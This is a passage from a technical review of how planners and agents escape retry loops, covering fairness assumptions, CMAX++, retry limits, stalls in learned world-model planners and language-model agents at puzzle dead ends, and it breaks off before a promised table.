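If every action is either always fair or always adversarial, a plan is certain to reach the goal when each state can be given a whole number, with 0 for the goal, that meets two conditions. A fair action must have at least one outcome with a lower number than the current state, and an adversarial action must have only outcomes with lower numbers. If pushing the door is fair, *outside* can have the number 1, because a push may lead inside. If pushing is adversarial, no number works for *outside*, because a push may leave the robot there, and the number would have to be lower than itself. The planner then has to choose the detour.

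Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the combined assumptions with a four-state problem. Action a leads from the start to one of two intermediate states, and from either of them action b leads to the goal or back to the start. This could describe a robot that wanders to one of two doors, pushes it, and returns to the corridor if the door stays shut. The only possible policy succeeds under three of the eight sets of assumptions they examine, and in all three b is fair without any condition. If only action a is fair, the robot would visit both doors infinitely often but might find both bolted every time. Making b fair on condition that action a stops occurring doesn't help either, because action a occurs infinitely often in every endless run and the condition is never met.

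The method lets a designer label dice as fair and doors as unfair, but it can't check whether those labels are correct. Labelling every push as adversarial keeps the robot from endlessly pushing a bolted door, but it also makes the robot take the detour, at a cost of 8, at doors it could have opened at an average cost of 2.

### Fairness with and without probabilities

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, distinguish two meanings of "fair". Stochastic fairness assumes that each outcome has a probability above zero, which may be unknown, and requires the policy to succeed with probability 1. Language-theoretic fairness is a condition on the sequence of states and actions and doesn't involve probability. The definition from Rodriguez and colleagues is language-theoretic.

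If the goal is to reach some state, the two meanings give the same answer for every policy with finite memory. They differ if the goal concerns the order of events. Aminof and colleagues use an example with three positions in a row. The agent always moves from the left or right to the middle, and from the middle it may go either way. The goal is to be on the left and to be there again two steps later.

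If the agent goes left from the middle with some fixed probability above zero, then with probability 1 it will eventually do so twice in a row and reach the goal. If it instead strictly alternates, going left, middle, right, middle, left and so on, it still goes both ways from the middle infinitely often, which satisfies the language-theoretic condition, but it never goes left twice in a row.

This difference caused an error in published algorithms. To plan for such goals, researchers often add a record of progress to each state and then assume fairness in the enlarged model. The enlarged model separates "middle, coming from the left" from "middle, coming from the right". An alternating agent that comes from the left always continues to the right, so its run counts as unfair and the planner ignores it. Adding the record therefore strengthens the fairness assumption. Aminof and colleagues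 found this mistake in three papers, whose algorithms appear to be correct if fairness is stochastic.

Neither meaning helps at the bolted door. The push has no chance of success there, and the door doesn't open even once.

### Optimism that runs out

Repeated attempts are certain to end, even without fairness, if each failed plan permanently rules out at least one possibility. With N possibilities, the agent can fail at most N − 1 times, because the true possibility is never ruled out.

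Some robots navigate unknown ground this way, much as the optimistic traveller in the Canadian Traveller Problem navigates roads. Under the freespace assumption, a robot treats every place it hasn't seen as passable until it meets an obstacle there. On a map with 10,000 cells, 300 of them blocked, it can discover a blocked cell at most 300 times. Each route it plans visits a cell at most once, so the robot arrives within about 3 million moves if there is a way through, the obstacles don't move and it never gets trapped.

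In *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (2011), Bonet and Geffner developed a more general method for problems with hidden facts, and they list the freespace assumption among the related ideas. The planner makes optimistic assumptions about what the agent can't see, which turns the original problem into a classical one. The agent acts, observes and replans. According to *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), this method is certain to reach the goal in a bounded number of steps if the problem has no dead ends and a belief width of 1. Belief width is roughly the number of hidden facts the planner must consider together, so at width 1 it can track each one separately.

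The same paper reports that the planner doesn't solve every instance of problems like Minesweeper. Working out everything the numbers on a Minesweeper board imply is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in all cases. The planner uses a fast method that misses some implications, so it may still allow for a possibility that an observation logically rules out.

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) proves a similar guarantee for a planner called SDR, which chooses one of the states the agent may be in and finds a plan that would work from there. The proof shows that the set of possible states shrinks each time the agent has to replan. Suppose a robot knows that a door is either bolted or will open at the first push. It assumes the door is unbolted and pushes. If the door stays shut, the only possible state left is *bolted*, so the robot then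 takes the detour, for a total cost of 9.

SDR's guarantee requires that there are no dead ends and no "belief dead ends", which are beliefs from which the agent can never become certain that it has reached the goal. For example, a robot that is in the right room but can never tell which room it is in would have no reason to stop looking.

### Learning what a failing action costs

These methods work only if the list of possible causes includes the real one. CMAX, which heavily penalises an action after it fails, needs no such list, but it does need a route to the goal that avoids every action already marked as faulty. *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) shows how this can fail when a robot drives laps on a track with icy patches that its model omits. Every action on the ice makes the robot skid, so CMAX eventually penalises every way off the ice, and the robot gets stuck.

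CMAX++ lets the robot keep using faulty actions and learns what they cost. If action a in state s leads to an unexpected state s′, the robot stores

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+V(s')$$

Here c(s,a) is the action's cost and V(s′) is the current estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from where the robot actually ended up. When the robot replans, it uses this stored figure for the faulty action and the original model for everything else.

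Suppose the detour around the bolted door takes eight moves that cost 1 each, and the planner searches far enough ahead to find the goal. The model predicts that a push will open the door, so V(*outside*) starts at 1. The first push leaves the robot outside, and the stored cost of pushing becomes 1 + 1 = 2. This is still less than 8, so V(*outside*) rises to 2 and the robot pushes again. The second failure raises the cost of pushing to 3, and the third raises it to 4.

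After seven failures, pushing and the detour both have an estimated cost of 8. The robot takes the detour then or after one more push, depending on how the planner breaks ties, for a total cost of 15 or 16. With CMAX, it would have taken the detour after the first push, for a total cost of 9. With CMAX++, the robot never detects the bolt, but each failure raises the estimated cost of pushing until the planner chooses the detour.

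The general argument works the same way. All the estimates start at or below the true costs, and the updates keep them there. If the robot went round a cycle without any estimate changing, each estimate would equal the cost of the next step plus the next estimate. Adding these up around the cycle would make the total cost of its steps zero, but every step costs something. At least one estimate must therefore rise on every trip round the cycle. The true costs are finite, so the estimates can't rise forever.

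Vemula and colleagues take their bound from earlier work on learning in deterministic systems. The robot reaches the goal within |S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states. The door example, with seven places along the detour, has 9 states, so the limit is 729 steps, though the robot needs at most 16. The simulated track has 160,000 states, so the limit is about 4·10¹⁵ steps, or 130 million years at one step per second.

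The robot did much better than this in practice. On ten tracks with five icy patches each, CMAX++ completed all 200 laps on every track, taking at most 10,000 steps per lap. CMAX did so on two tracks, though it found more efficient routes in the early laps.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a heavy object onto a taller table 20 times, using a model that treated the object as light. Every route involved lifting, so the arm could not avoid the actions that the model predicted wrongly. CMAX completed the first repetition in all five test arrangements but the twentieth in only one. CMAX++ completed every repetition in all five. Another method trained a neural network to correct the model's predictions. It averaged 56 steps for the first repetition, compared with 17 for CMAX++, and completed the twentieth in two arrangements.

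Vemula and colleagues also combine CMAX and CMAX++ in an adaptive version. It avoids faulty actions, as CMAX does, if the cost of doing so is at most α times the CMAX++ estimate, and it lowers α over successive repetitions. After one failed push at the door, the detour costs 8 and the CMAX++ estimate is 2, so the robot takes the detour at once if α is 4 or more.

### What can break the guarantee

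The proof for CMAX++ relies on the *optimistic model assumption*. From every state, the best route in the model must cost no more than the best route in the world:

$$\hat V^*(s)\le V^*(s)$$

A model that leaves out a bolt, a patch of ice or the weight of an object usually satisfies this assumption, since these things make the task harder. The assumption fails if the model leaves out a way to succeed. If the robot's model doesn't include the detour, for example, the estimated cost of pushing rises to 10, 100 and 1,000, but the planner has no alternative to compare it with, so the robot pushes forever. If the model does include the detour, the robot still pushes for a while because the model is optimistic about the push, and it leaves only because the model is also optimistic enough about the alternatives. Vemula and colleagues acknowledge that building a model that satisfies the assumption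 can require a lot of knowledge about the task.

The robot's starting estimates must be optimistic too, and they must be consistent, meaning that the estimate for one state can exceed the estimate for the next by at most the cost of the step between them.

The proof requires a route to the goal from every state, so it doesn't apply when there are dead ends. Once the agent has fallen through the ice, its true distance to the goal is infinite, and its estimates can rise forever without leading to a better choice.

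The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. If failures are random, one unlucky attempt can make a good action look faulty. For example, CMAX would stop trying a door that opens nine times in ten if the first push failed. A single failure affects CMAX++ less because it adds only a little to the estimated cost. But in its basic form, CMAX++ replaces the stored estimate after each attempt instead of averaging over attempts, so it doesn't learn the average cost.

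The loop can return if the robot loses its stored costs. For example, if a software restart erases them after every five pushes, the estimate for pushing goes back to 1 each time, and the robot never reaches the seven failures that would make it leave.

CMAX++ doesn't have to represent the cause of a failure, but its states must distinguish situations where an action works from those where it doesn't. Suppose people bolt the door only on some days, and the day isn't part of the state. A robot that learns on a bolted day that pushing costs 9 will take the detour on every later day, so it never discovers that the door is sometimes open.

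States that are too detailed cause the opposite problem. If the state includes the battery level, every push starts from a new state in which the robot has never tried pushing. The model predicts success each time, and the robot pushes until the battery is flat. The version of CMAX++ for large problems reduces this risk by applying each correction to nearby states as well, but someone has to choose how near those states must be.

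### What a limit on retries costs

Many systems use simpler rules to stop retries. The acting system in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* excludes each method that fails. When a task has no methods left, the system returns to the larger task that contains it and tries another method there. If it runs out of methods at the top level, it reports failure. The number of methods is finite, so the retries eventually end, whether or not the system has reached its goal.

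The system keeps a separate list of failed methods for each attempt at a task. If another method for the larger task also requires getting through the door, the list for the door starts empty, so the robot may push the door again. The paper suggests including details such as a sensor's position in the description of a method. An attempt from a new position then counts as a different method, which allows a second attempt where one might succeed.

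These rules cost something if failures are independent, because the robot may give up on an action that would soon have worked. Let a push cost 1 and work with probability p, and let the robot take a detour of cost d after n failures. Its expected cost is

$$\frac1p+(1-p)^n\Big(d-\frac1p\Big)$$

The first term is the cost of pushing until the door opens. The second is the chance that all n pushes fail, multiplied by the extra cost of leaving at that point. The table shows how the limit affects the cost at three types of door when the detour has a cost of 8.

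| Rule | Pushes allowed | Opens half the time | Opens one time in ten | Bolted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour at once | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exclude the push after one failure | 1 | 5 | 8.20 | 9 |
| Allow two more tries | 3 | 2.75 | 8.54 | 11 |
| CMAX++, leaving when costs are equal | 7 | 2.05 | 9.04 | 15 |
| Wait for 95 percent confidence | 23 | 2.00 | 9.82 | 31 |
| No limit | – | 2 | 10 | never ends |

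Ruling out another push after one failure has a low cost at a bolted door, but at a door that opens half the time it raises the cost from 2 to 5. Allowing two more tries, as the acting system did in its delivery task, removes most of this increase. At the door that opens one time in ten, retrying is a mistake even though the failures are independent, so a stricter limit lowers the cost.

A limit of seven pushes works reasonably well even if the robot knows nothing about the door. If the door would open within seven pushes, the robot spends no more effort than it would without a limit. Otherwise it spends 15, compared with 8 for a robot that knew in advance how many pushes the door needed. Its effort is therefore always less than twice the minimum possible with hindsight. A robot that knows how common bolts are can choose a better limit, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

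A planner can use the chain of failure-counting states described earlier instead of a fixed limit. If failures are independent and the chain's chances of success are correct, those chances are all the same and using the chain does not worsen the planner's performance. But the chances are hard to estimate. If each push has a one-in-two chance of opening a door, only one door in 128 is still shut after seven pushes, so collecting 100 observations of an eighth push would take about 12,800 doors.

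Counting failures doesn't make a proof that assumes fairness any more reliable, because the last state of a finite counter must represent every larger number of failures. A planner that assumes fairness in that state can keep repeating the failing action forever.

Of these rules, the one based on measured success rates keeps the robot trying longest. If the robot waits for clear evidence, as Martin and Allen's planner does, it gives up only after the 23 consecutive failures calculated earlier. At a door that opens half the time, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 8 million, so the robot almost never gives up by mistake. At a bolted door, however, its cost is 31.

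A planner can learn more from its record by sorting attempts by circumstance. In Martin and Allen's railway example, the robot has coupled cars successfully in 501 of 1,002 attempts overall, and in 501 of 800 when the engine and both cars were in the same city. The plausible success rates for same-city attempts, 0.59 to 0.66, are all above the overall range of 0.47 to 0.53, so the planner treats being in the same city as a precondition. When it also considers which cars are loaded, it finds 75 successes in 100 attempts, which gives a range of 0.66 to 0.82. This just overlaps the same-city range, so the planner ignores the load until it has more data.

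This works only for circumstances that the planner can recognise. If it can't tell which city the cars are in, Martin and Allen expect it to stop trying once it is confident that the action rarely works. It would then also stop when the cars are in the same city and the action has a good chance of success.

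## Planners that stall on learned models of the world

The planners described so far have used models whose states a person defined, such as *outside* and *inside*. A robot that works from camera images can instead learn its model from recordings of earlier movements. Such a model, called a learned world model, takes an image and an action and predicts what follows. In many current world models, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the embedding of the next image rather than the image itself. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

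A user sets the task by supplying an image of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. Lee, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, write the cost of a plan as

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\alpha_k\,\lVert \hat z_{t+k}-z_g\rVert^2$$

Here ẑ is the predicted embedding after k steps, z_g is the embedding of the goal image, and the weights α set how much each step counts. In the experiments, a plan has five steps, and each step is a chunk of five small movements. The robot executes only the first chunk, takes a new image and plans again, a cycle called model predictive control. The weights put about 3 percent of the cost on the image that the executed chunk leads to and 51 percent on the last image of the plan, so the planner picks the first chunk mainly for what it predicts will come later.

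Planners usually search for a plan with a low J in one of two ways. Gradient descent starts from one plan and repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers J. To save time, it usually starts from the unexecuted part of the previous plan, which engineers call a warm start. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many random plans, keeps the best ones and samples again around them.

### Blocks that stop moving

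Lee and colleagues studied simulated tasks in which a disc-shaped agent pushes a block to a target position and angle, replanning up to 30 times. They tested 15 settings: seven block shapes, three of them absent from the model's training data, and eight visual conditions, from ordinary images to blurred, darkened or recoloured ones. Using gradient descent, the planner succeeded in 53.3 percent of episodes with a T-shaped block that was in the training data, and in 23.3 percent with a square block that was not.

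A failed episode counted as a stall if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees between the 20th and 30th planning steps. In 12 of the 15 settings, at least 96 percent of failures were stalls. Those settings included the familiar shapes and ordinary images, so unfamiliar scenes can't be the main explanation.

During stalls with the T, the square, an I-shaped block and ordinary images, the model predicted that each chunk would lower the planning cost by 0.030 to 0.095, but the actual reduction was zero. Even a predicted reduction of 0.030 is large, since the typical successful episode with the T ended with a total cost of only 0.021. In 69 to 96 percent of the failures in these four settings, the agent was also nearly motionless, moving less than 2 pixels per planning step.

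A stall is a retry loop much like the one at the bolted door. The model predicts a single certain outcome for each chunk, so it in effect assigns probability 1 to progress that doesn't happen.

### Why the planner repeats itself

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues examined 101 failed episodes at the 25th planning step, when the agent was motionless in all of them. They compared the planner's own plan with 51 simple plans, each a straight movement followed by holding still, and with eight plans found from new random starting points. They scored every plan twice, once on the model's predictions and once on the images the simulator produced when the agent carried out the plan.

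The model overrated staying in place in 98 percent of the stalls with the T. It also underrated moving, typically giving the best simple plan a cost 92 percent too high. In some stalls, at least one simple plan would have completed the task, but the model never gave such a plan a lower cost than staying. When the same cost formula was applied to the simulator's correct images, such a plan had a lower cost than staying in 58 percent of these stalls with the T and 77 percent with ordinary images.

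The test may cause some of this underrating, because moving and then holding still is rare in the training data. Correct predictions would not always have been enough either, because in 45 percent of the stalls with the T, no simple plan lowered the true cost by 5 percent or more.

A warm start makes the planner repeat the actions it overrates. The typical chunk moves the agent out and back to nearly where it began. The planner then receives nearly the same image, starts from nearly the same plan and finds nearly the same answer. Consecutive chunks in failed episodes typically differed by only 7 to 8 percent, and the planner's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps.

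CEM helps separate the two causes because it samples new plans at every step. With CEM, consecutive chunks differed greatly and the agent never sat still, but the block stayed in place in 90 to 99 percent of the failures with the T, the I and ordinary images. The warm start therefore explains why the agent stops moving, but the block stalls even without it.

Frequent replanning can also hide a bad model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) points out that a planner can rank actions badly and still succeed often, because replanning at every step lets it correct a wrong choice before it does much harm. But the planner can only make that correction if the wrong choice changes something it can observe, and a stalled chunk doesn't.

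### Three ways to break the loop

Lee and colleagues' first remedy is a residual memory, which stores the model's errors during the current episode. After each chunk a_i from embedding z_i, it records the difference r_i between the embedding that the agent observed and the one that the model had predicted. When the planner considers an action a from embedding z, it corrects the prediction with the errors from similar situations:

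$$\hat z_{\text{new}}=\hat z+\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\max\big(1,\sum_i w_i\big)},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2}-\frac{d(z,z_i)^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\Big)$$

The weight w_i is 1 for the same action in the same situation and shrinks towards 0 as either one differs more. The two σ values set how fast it shrinks, and d is the distance between embeddings. With σ_a = 1 and one stored error from the same situation, an action at distance 1 receives 61 percent of the correction and an action at distance 3 receives about 1 percent. If the agent has repeated a chunk five times, the weights add up to 5 and the formula applies the average error, not five times the error.

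A robot with this memory would leave the bolted door after one push. The corrected model would predict that another push leaves it outside, so the detour would look better. Lee and colleagues also tested a penalty like CMAX's on chunks that had left the agent in place. The penalty raised success with the T from 53.3 to 64.7 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for the memory.

Another remedy is to drop the warm start and begin every search from a random plan. This can help because gradient descent finds a good plan only near its starting point, so different starts lead to different plans. Any plan that moves the agent also gives the planner a new situation to work from.

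The third remedy, fine-tuning, corrects the model before the agent is deployed. Lee and colleagues ran the original planner on separate practice episodes, then trained part of the model to predict what had happened in them, including the stalls. They used 379 runs with familiar shapes for one model and 89 runs with ordinary images for the other.

The table shows the percentage of 150 episodes in which each version succeeded. The last row is AdaJEPA, an existing method that keeps adjusting the model's weights during the task.

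| Method | T | I (unfamiliar) | Square (unfamiliar) | Ordinary images | Red block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 53.3 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 64.0 | 11.3 |
| Memory | 68.7 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 76.7 | 10.7 |
| Random starts | 66.0 | 44.7 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.0 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 66.0 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning and memory | 78.7 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 80.7 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning and random starts | 76.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
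| AdaJEPA | 84.7 | 48.0 | 36.7 | 84.0 | 8.7 |

Fine-tuning alone reduced the failures with the T from 70 to 48, but the agent was still motionless in 94 percent of the remaining failures. Without fine-tuning, the memory cut that share to between 5 and 9 percent across the first four settings. The memory's contents matter, since random corrections of the same size had almost no effect.

When Lee and colleagues combined random starts with fine-tuning, the agent moved in every remaining failure, but the block didn't move in 76 to 92 percent of them. Random starts don't change the model's predictions, which also limits how much they help when the images change. Across seven visual conditions, random starts with fine-tuning achieved 31 percent of AdaJEPA's improvement over the original planner, and the memory with fine-tuning achieved 72 percent.

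Both combinations also failed in some episodes that the original planner would have solved. In 600 new episodes, fine-tuning with the memory turned 134 failures into successes and 41 successes into failures. With random starts, it turned 161 failures into successes and 54 successes into failures.

The success of random starts makes it harder to tell whether the search or the model caused the failures. At any single step, searching again from new starting points rarely found a plan that the model rated better, so the search seemed to be working. But over a whole episode, a different search with the same model avoided many failures. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) would class those failures as search errors, not model errors.

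The remedies are specific to this kind of loop. With CEM, fine-tuning alone did about as well as fine-tuning with the memory. On two other world models, 74 to 89 percent of failures were again stalls, but the agent mostly kept moving. Fine-tuning with the memory raised success from 30.7 to 36.7 percent on one and left it at 52.0 percent on the other.

### When the encoder or the objective is at fault

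None of the remedies helped much with the red block. To find out why, Lee and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover the block's angle from the embedding. The formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the angle with ordinary images, but only 49 percent with the red block. The block's position was still recoverable. A planner that compares these embeddings largely ignores the angle, however accurate its predictions are. The agent kept moving in these episodes, and the model predicted that its chunks would make matters worse, so the agent wasn't stuck in a loop caused by the model wrongly predicting progress.

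In a medium-sized maze, the planner stalled because its objective was wrong, even though the model's predictions were accurate. Under two of the three sets of dynamics, 41 to 55 percent of failures ended with the agent motionless, and the model's estimate of the cost of staying still was typically off by only 1 percent. Some simple plans would have taken the agent closer to the goal, but in at least 93 percent of these stalls, none lowered the cost noticeably, even when Lee and colleagues computed it from the simulator's images. The agent had reached a local minimum, a point where every small change looks worse. The memory changed the success rate by at most 5.3 percentage points. Random starts lowered it under all three sets of dynamics, in one case from 76.7 to 62.0 percent.

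In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) explain how such minima arise when a robot arm handles objects. Reaching for a cup and grasping it can make the scene look less like the photograph of the finished task, and a planner that searches only a few steps ahead doesn't predict far enough to find the later improvement. On a real arm with four pick-and-place tasks, a planner that aimed directly at the final photograph failed in all 80 trials. When a video model supplied a series of intermediate images, the planner succeeded in 55.0 percent of trials. Starting each search from actions proposed by a trained control policy raised this to 68.8 percent.

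More accurate predictions may not help with distant goals. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using a world model reached 94.0 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26.0 percent of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions reached the distant goals most often.

### An average of several futures

A world model can also mislead a planner when an action has several possible results. Chowdhury and colleagues, who devised the thin-ice and locked-door examples, trace the problem to squared-error training. Suppose an agent on the ice gets across half the time, which we code as 1, and falls through half the time, which we code as 0. If the model predicts y, its average squared error is

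$$0.5\,(1-y)^2+0.5\,y^2$$

This is smallest at y = 0.5, so training pushes the model towards a result halfway between crossing and falling, which never happens. The prediction shows no clear fall, so the planner chooses the direct path, which takes an average of 30 steps instead of 20.

The same averaging could make the robot keep pushing the door after it fails to open. Suppose *outside* is coded as 0 and *inside* as 1, and half the doors in the training data were bolted while the rest opened at once. The model would predict 0.5 for every push. The predicted squared distance to the goal would fall from 1 to 0.25, so pushing would look like progress. A failed push wouldn't change the prediction, so the robot would push again.

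On the ice, the agent can't recover from its first failure. In seven of the nine tasks on which Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method, an agent or object can fall, break or slip into a hole, which puts the goal out of reach. In both cases the planner scores a single, overly favourable future, but it loops if the failure changes nothing and reaches a dead end if the failure can't be undone.

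Chowdhury and colleagues prove that more searching cannot fix this. Suppose two worlds differ only in the ice. In one, crossing always works and takes 10 steps. In the other, the ice can break as before, so crossing takes 30 steps on average. The detour takes 20 steps in both. The embeddings can be chosen so that the average prediction is identical in the two worlds, and a planner that uses only the average must then behave the same way in both. It therefore loses an average of 10 steps in the dangerous world if it crosses, or 10 steps in the safe one if it takes the detour.

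An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is consistent with the proof. On four tasks, they gave a single-future planner 20 to 22 times as many sampled plans, so that it took as long as their method. Its average success rate rose only from 59.6 to 61.8 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for their method.

### Scoring the time to the goal

Chowdhury and colleagues keep the world model unchanged and add three components to the planner. The first is a small network that adds random variation to each prediction, trained to match the size and pattern of the model's errors on unseen episodes. The planner samples eight predicted futures for each plan. At one moment on the ice, when the real chance of falling was 0.29, the original prediction showed no fall, but two of the eight sampled futures included one.

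The second component replaces distance to the goal with an estimate of the time needed to get there. Ordinary distance is the same in both directions, and this causes trouble. Let z be the state just before a fall, z′ the state after it and g the goal. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric estimate d also puts the way back at one step or less, and then

$$d(z',g)\;\le\;d(z',z)+d(z,g)\;\le\;1+d(z,g)$$

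The fall would add at most one step to the estimated time, even though the agent will never arrive. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore let the estimate differ by direction. Training raises the estimated times between random pairs of images but keeps the time between consecutive images at about one step or less. No recorded episode leads back out of the ice, so no constraint keeps the estimate for that direction low. The network thus learns which outcomes are irreversible without needing labels.

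The third component lets a plan branch after one or two steps, depending on what the agent has observed by then. The planner sorts the eight futures into two groups by how similar they look at that point, and the plan must continue in the same way for every future in a group. This rule is the non-anticipativity constraint, applied to a learned model. The planner can then account for the benefit of checking the switch that shows which door is locked, which reduces the expected time from 14 steps to 12.

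The table shows average success on four tasks, two with a moving agent and two with a jointed arm. With the hazard switched off, a planner that used a single future solved at least 99.5 percent of the episodes of each task.

| Components added | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4 |
| Sampled futures | 61.9 |
| Time to goal | 67.9 |
| Branching | 61.2 |
| Sampled futures and branching | 63.4 |
| Time to goal and branching | 70.1 |
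| Sampled futures and time to goal | 88.9 |
| All three | 91.4 |

Most of the gain comes from combining sampled futures with the time estimate. With sampling, the planner's predictions include the fall, but a score based on distance hardly penalises it. The direction of the time estimate also matters, since a symmetric version with the same eight futures reached only 61.1 percent.

Branching added little on these tasks because the agent gets no warning before a fall. It mattered more with the locked door, where it raised success from 59.0 to 87.0 percent when Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator. It also raised the share of episodes in which the agent visited the switch from zero to 73.5 percent.

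Across all nine tasks, the full method averaged 66.8 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for the world model's published planner and 60.0 percent for the method without branching. The gap between the full method and the version without branching may be overstated, because on four tasks the latter's figures match a run with 32 futures. Using the better results from eight futures would raise its average to about 64 percent.

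The method didn't help where planning failed for other reasons. In one task, a robot arm carries a cube over a table with a hole in it. The embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches only the arm's pose. The planner succeeded in 0.5 percent of episodes, and a single-future planner never succeeded, even with the hazard switched off. In another task, the agent has to push a block around a pit, and the safe route first leads away from the goal image. The full method succeeded in 13.5 percent of episodes, while the published planner, which pushed straight across, succeeded in 37.5 percent.

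### Targets that cannot be reached

Intermediate targets help a planner get past local minima, but a program that generates them can produce states the agent can't reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this in a grid world where an agent must collect a sword and a shield, neither of which it can drop, before facing a monster. Some generated targets can't be reached from any state, such as a scene with no agent in it. Others can be reached from some states but not from the agent's current one. For example, an agent that already holds both items may plan a route through a state in which it holds neither. About 3 percent of the targets were of the first kind and 5 percent were of the second.

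These rates are low, but a planner searches for the most promising route, and an impossible shortcut can look very promising. Zhao (2025) concludes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that most such agents "blindly trust the targets they hallucinate".

Zhao and colleagues address this with a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. After each move, the estimate for the old state becomes one more than the estimate for the new state. If the agent can never reach the target, the estimate keeps rising, much as the cost of pushing the door rises with CMAX++. The planner can then reject the target and generate another, or explore at random.

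A common method trains such networks only on states that the agent reached later in the same episode, so the training data contain no impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues took half their training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. With their network, fewer plans relied on unreachable targets, and two different planners did better on unfamiliar tasks.

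Searching for intermediate targets can make the problem worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second, higher-level planner to a world model. It searches for a sequence of intermediate embeddings leading to the goal, and the original planner aims at the first one. For goals 50 steps away in a block-pushing task, this lowered the success rate from 52.7 to 38.7 percent. When the researchers instead supplied real intermediate states from recorded episodes, the success rate rose to 73.3 percent, so the original planner could follow good targets.

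Caselli and colleagues compared the prediction errors of two-stage plans from recorded behaviour with those of plans chosen by the search. For the recorded plans, the error was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second. For the chosen plans, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The search had found plans that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but had a poor first target, which was the one the agent had to act on. Keeping the search close to behaviour in the training data raised success to 48.7 percent. Success reached 64.0 percent when the agent also kept to one sequence of targets instead of choosing new ones along the way.

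Liu and colleagues' robot arm can't pursue an unreachable target image for long, because it moves on to the next image after two planning steps whether or not it has reached the current one. This limit may also leave the arm no time to try again after it misses a grasp. In a simulated pushing task, replacing the generated images with images from an expert's run raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on short tasks and 30 on longer ones. Unreachable images and badly timed ones may each explain part of that difference.

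*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) reports a true retry loop caused by generated targets. In simulation, a four-legged robot walks through a building towards a named object. One network predicts the next target from the current image, and a world model finds the movements to reach it. When the robot is pressed against a wall, the image stays the same, so a deterministic network produces the same target at every step. The world model also predicts progress even though the wall blocks the way. About 88 percent of failures with the deterministic network ended with the robot stuck.

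A version that samples its targets at random got stuck nearly as often as the deterministic version, in 21.5 percent of episodes compared with 26.5 percent, but it freed itself in 77.5 percent of those cases compared with 46.5 percent. Its overall success rate was 90.7 percent, compared with 82.0 percent. Drawing one target per step worked as well as drawing four or eight and choosing the best, so the benefit came from trying something different after each failure.

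Random targets were worse on the other two benchmarks, where getting stuck was less of a problem. They lowered success on a set of tabletop tasks from 89.0 to 82.5 percent. They also lowered the score in a block-pushing task, where the most common failure began when the pushing tool left the camera's view, which happened in 29 percent of the deterministic version's episodes. The embedding then did not contain the tool's position, and the network kept generating targets that showed the tool next to the block.

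## Language-model agents that retry at dead ends

In a language-model agent, a language model reads the task and a transcript of everything so far, then writes its next action, such as a click or a call to a program. Software executes the action and adds the result to the transcript. Unlike the robot at the door, the agent has no table of outcome probabilities, so nobody can look up the chance of success it assigned to an action.

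Many of these agents write a short reason before each action. The reason can show whether the agent treats a failure as a slip, such as a missed click, or as a fact about the world, such as a bolted door. The stated reason may not be what produced the action, so the most useful experiments change the information the agent is given and record both its reasons and its behaviour.

### Puzzles that become unsolvable without warning

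In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games. The agents saw screenshots and played by clicking and dragging. The levels form 16 objectives, each with a one-hour time limit, and a human player completed all 16. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, had an overall success rate of 91.7 percent. Seven of the ten general-purpose models completed nothing above medium difficulty.

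In one of the games, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place. The player moves screws into empty holes until the boards come off. A move that releases no board uses up a hole, and once no holes are empty, the level is lost. There is no message saying so. The game rejects every further move until the player presses the restart button, so the board is a dead end for any plan that doesn't include restarting.

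The human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents, so reaching one isn't in itself a sign of poor play.

Zhang and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on dead ends with GPT-5.6-Sol and repeated the main ones with two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. In these experiments, the agents made 73 moves with only one free hole left, and 55 of those moves ended the level. For 28 of the 55, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would release a board. These predictions are the nearest equivalent here to an illusory success probability, because the agent expected a result that the move could not have. The count of 28 is approximate because the researchers identified the predictions by searching for words such as "release".

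### How agents explain a rejected move

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents notice that a board is lost by placing GPT-5.6-Sol at 24 dead ends for five minutes each. They ran each dead end three times, once with no extra information, once with a true message that the board was lost, and once with that message plus the name of the restart button. The table gives the number of runs out of 24 for each condition.

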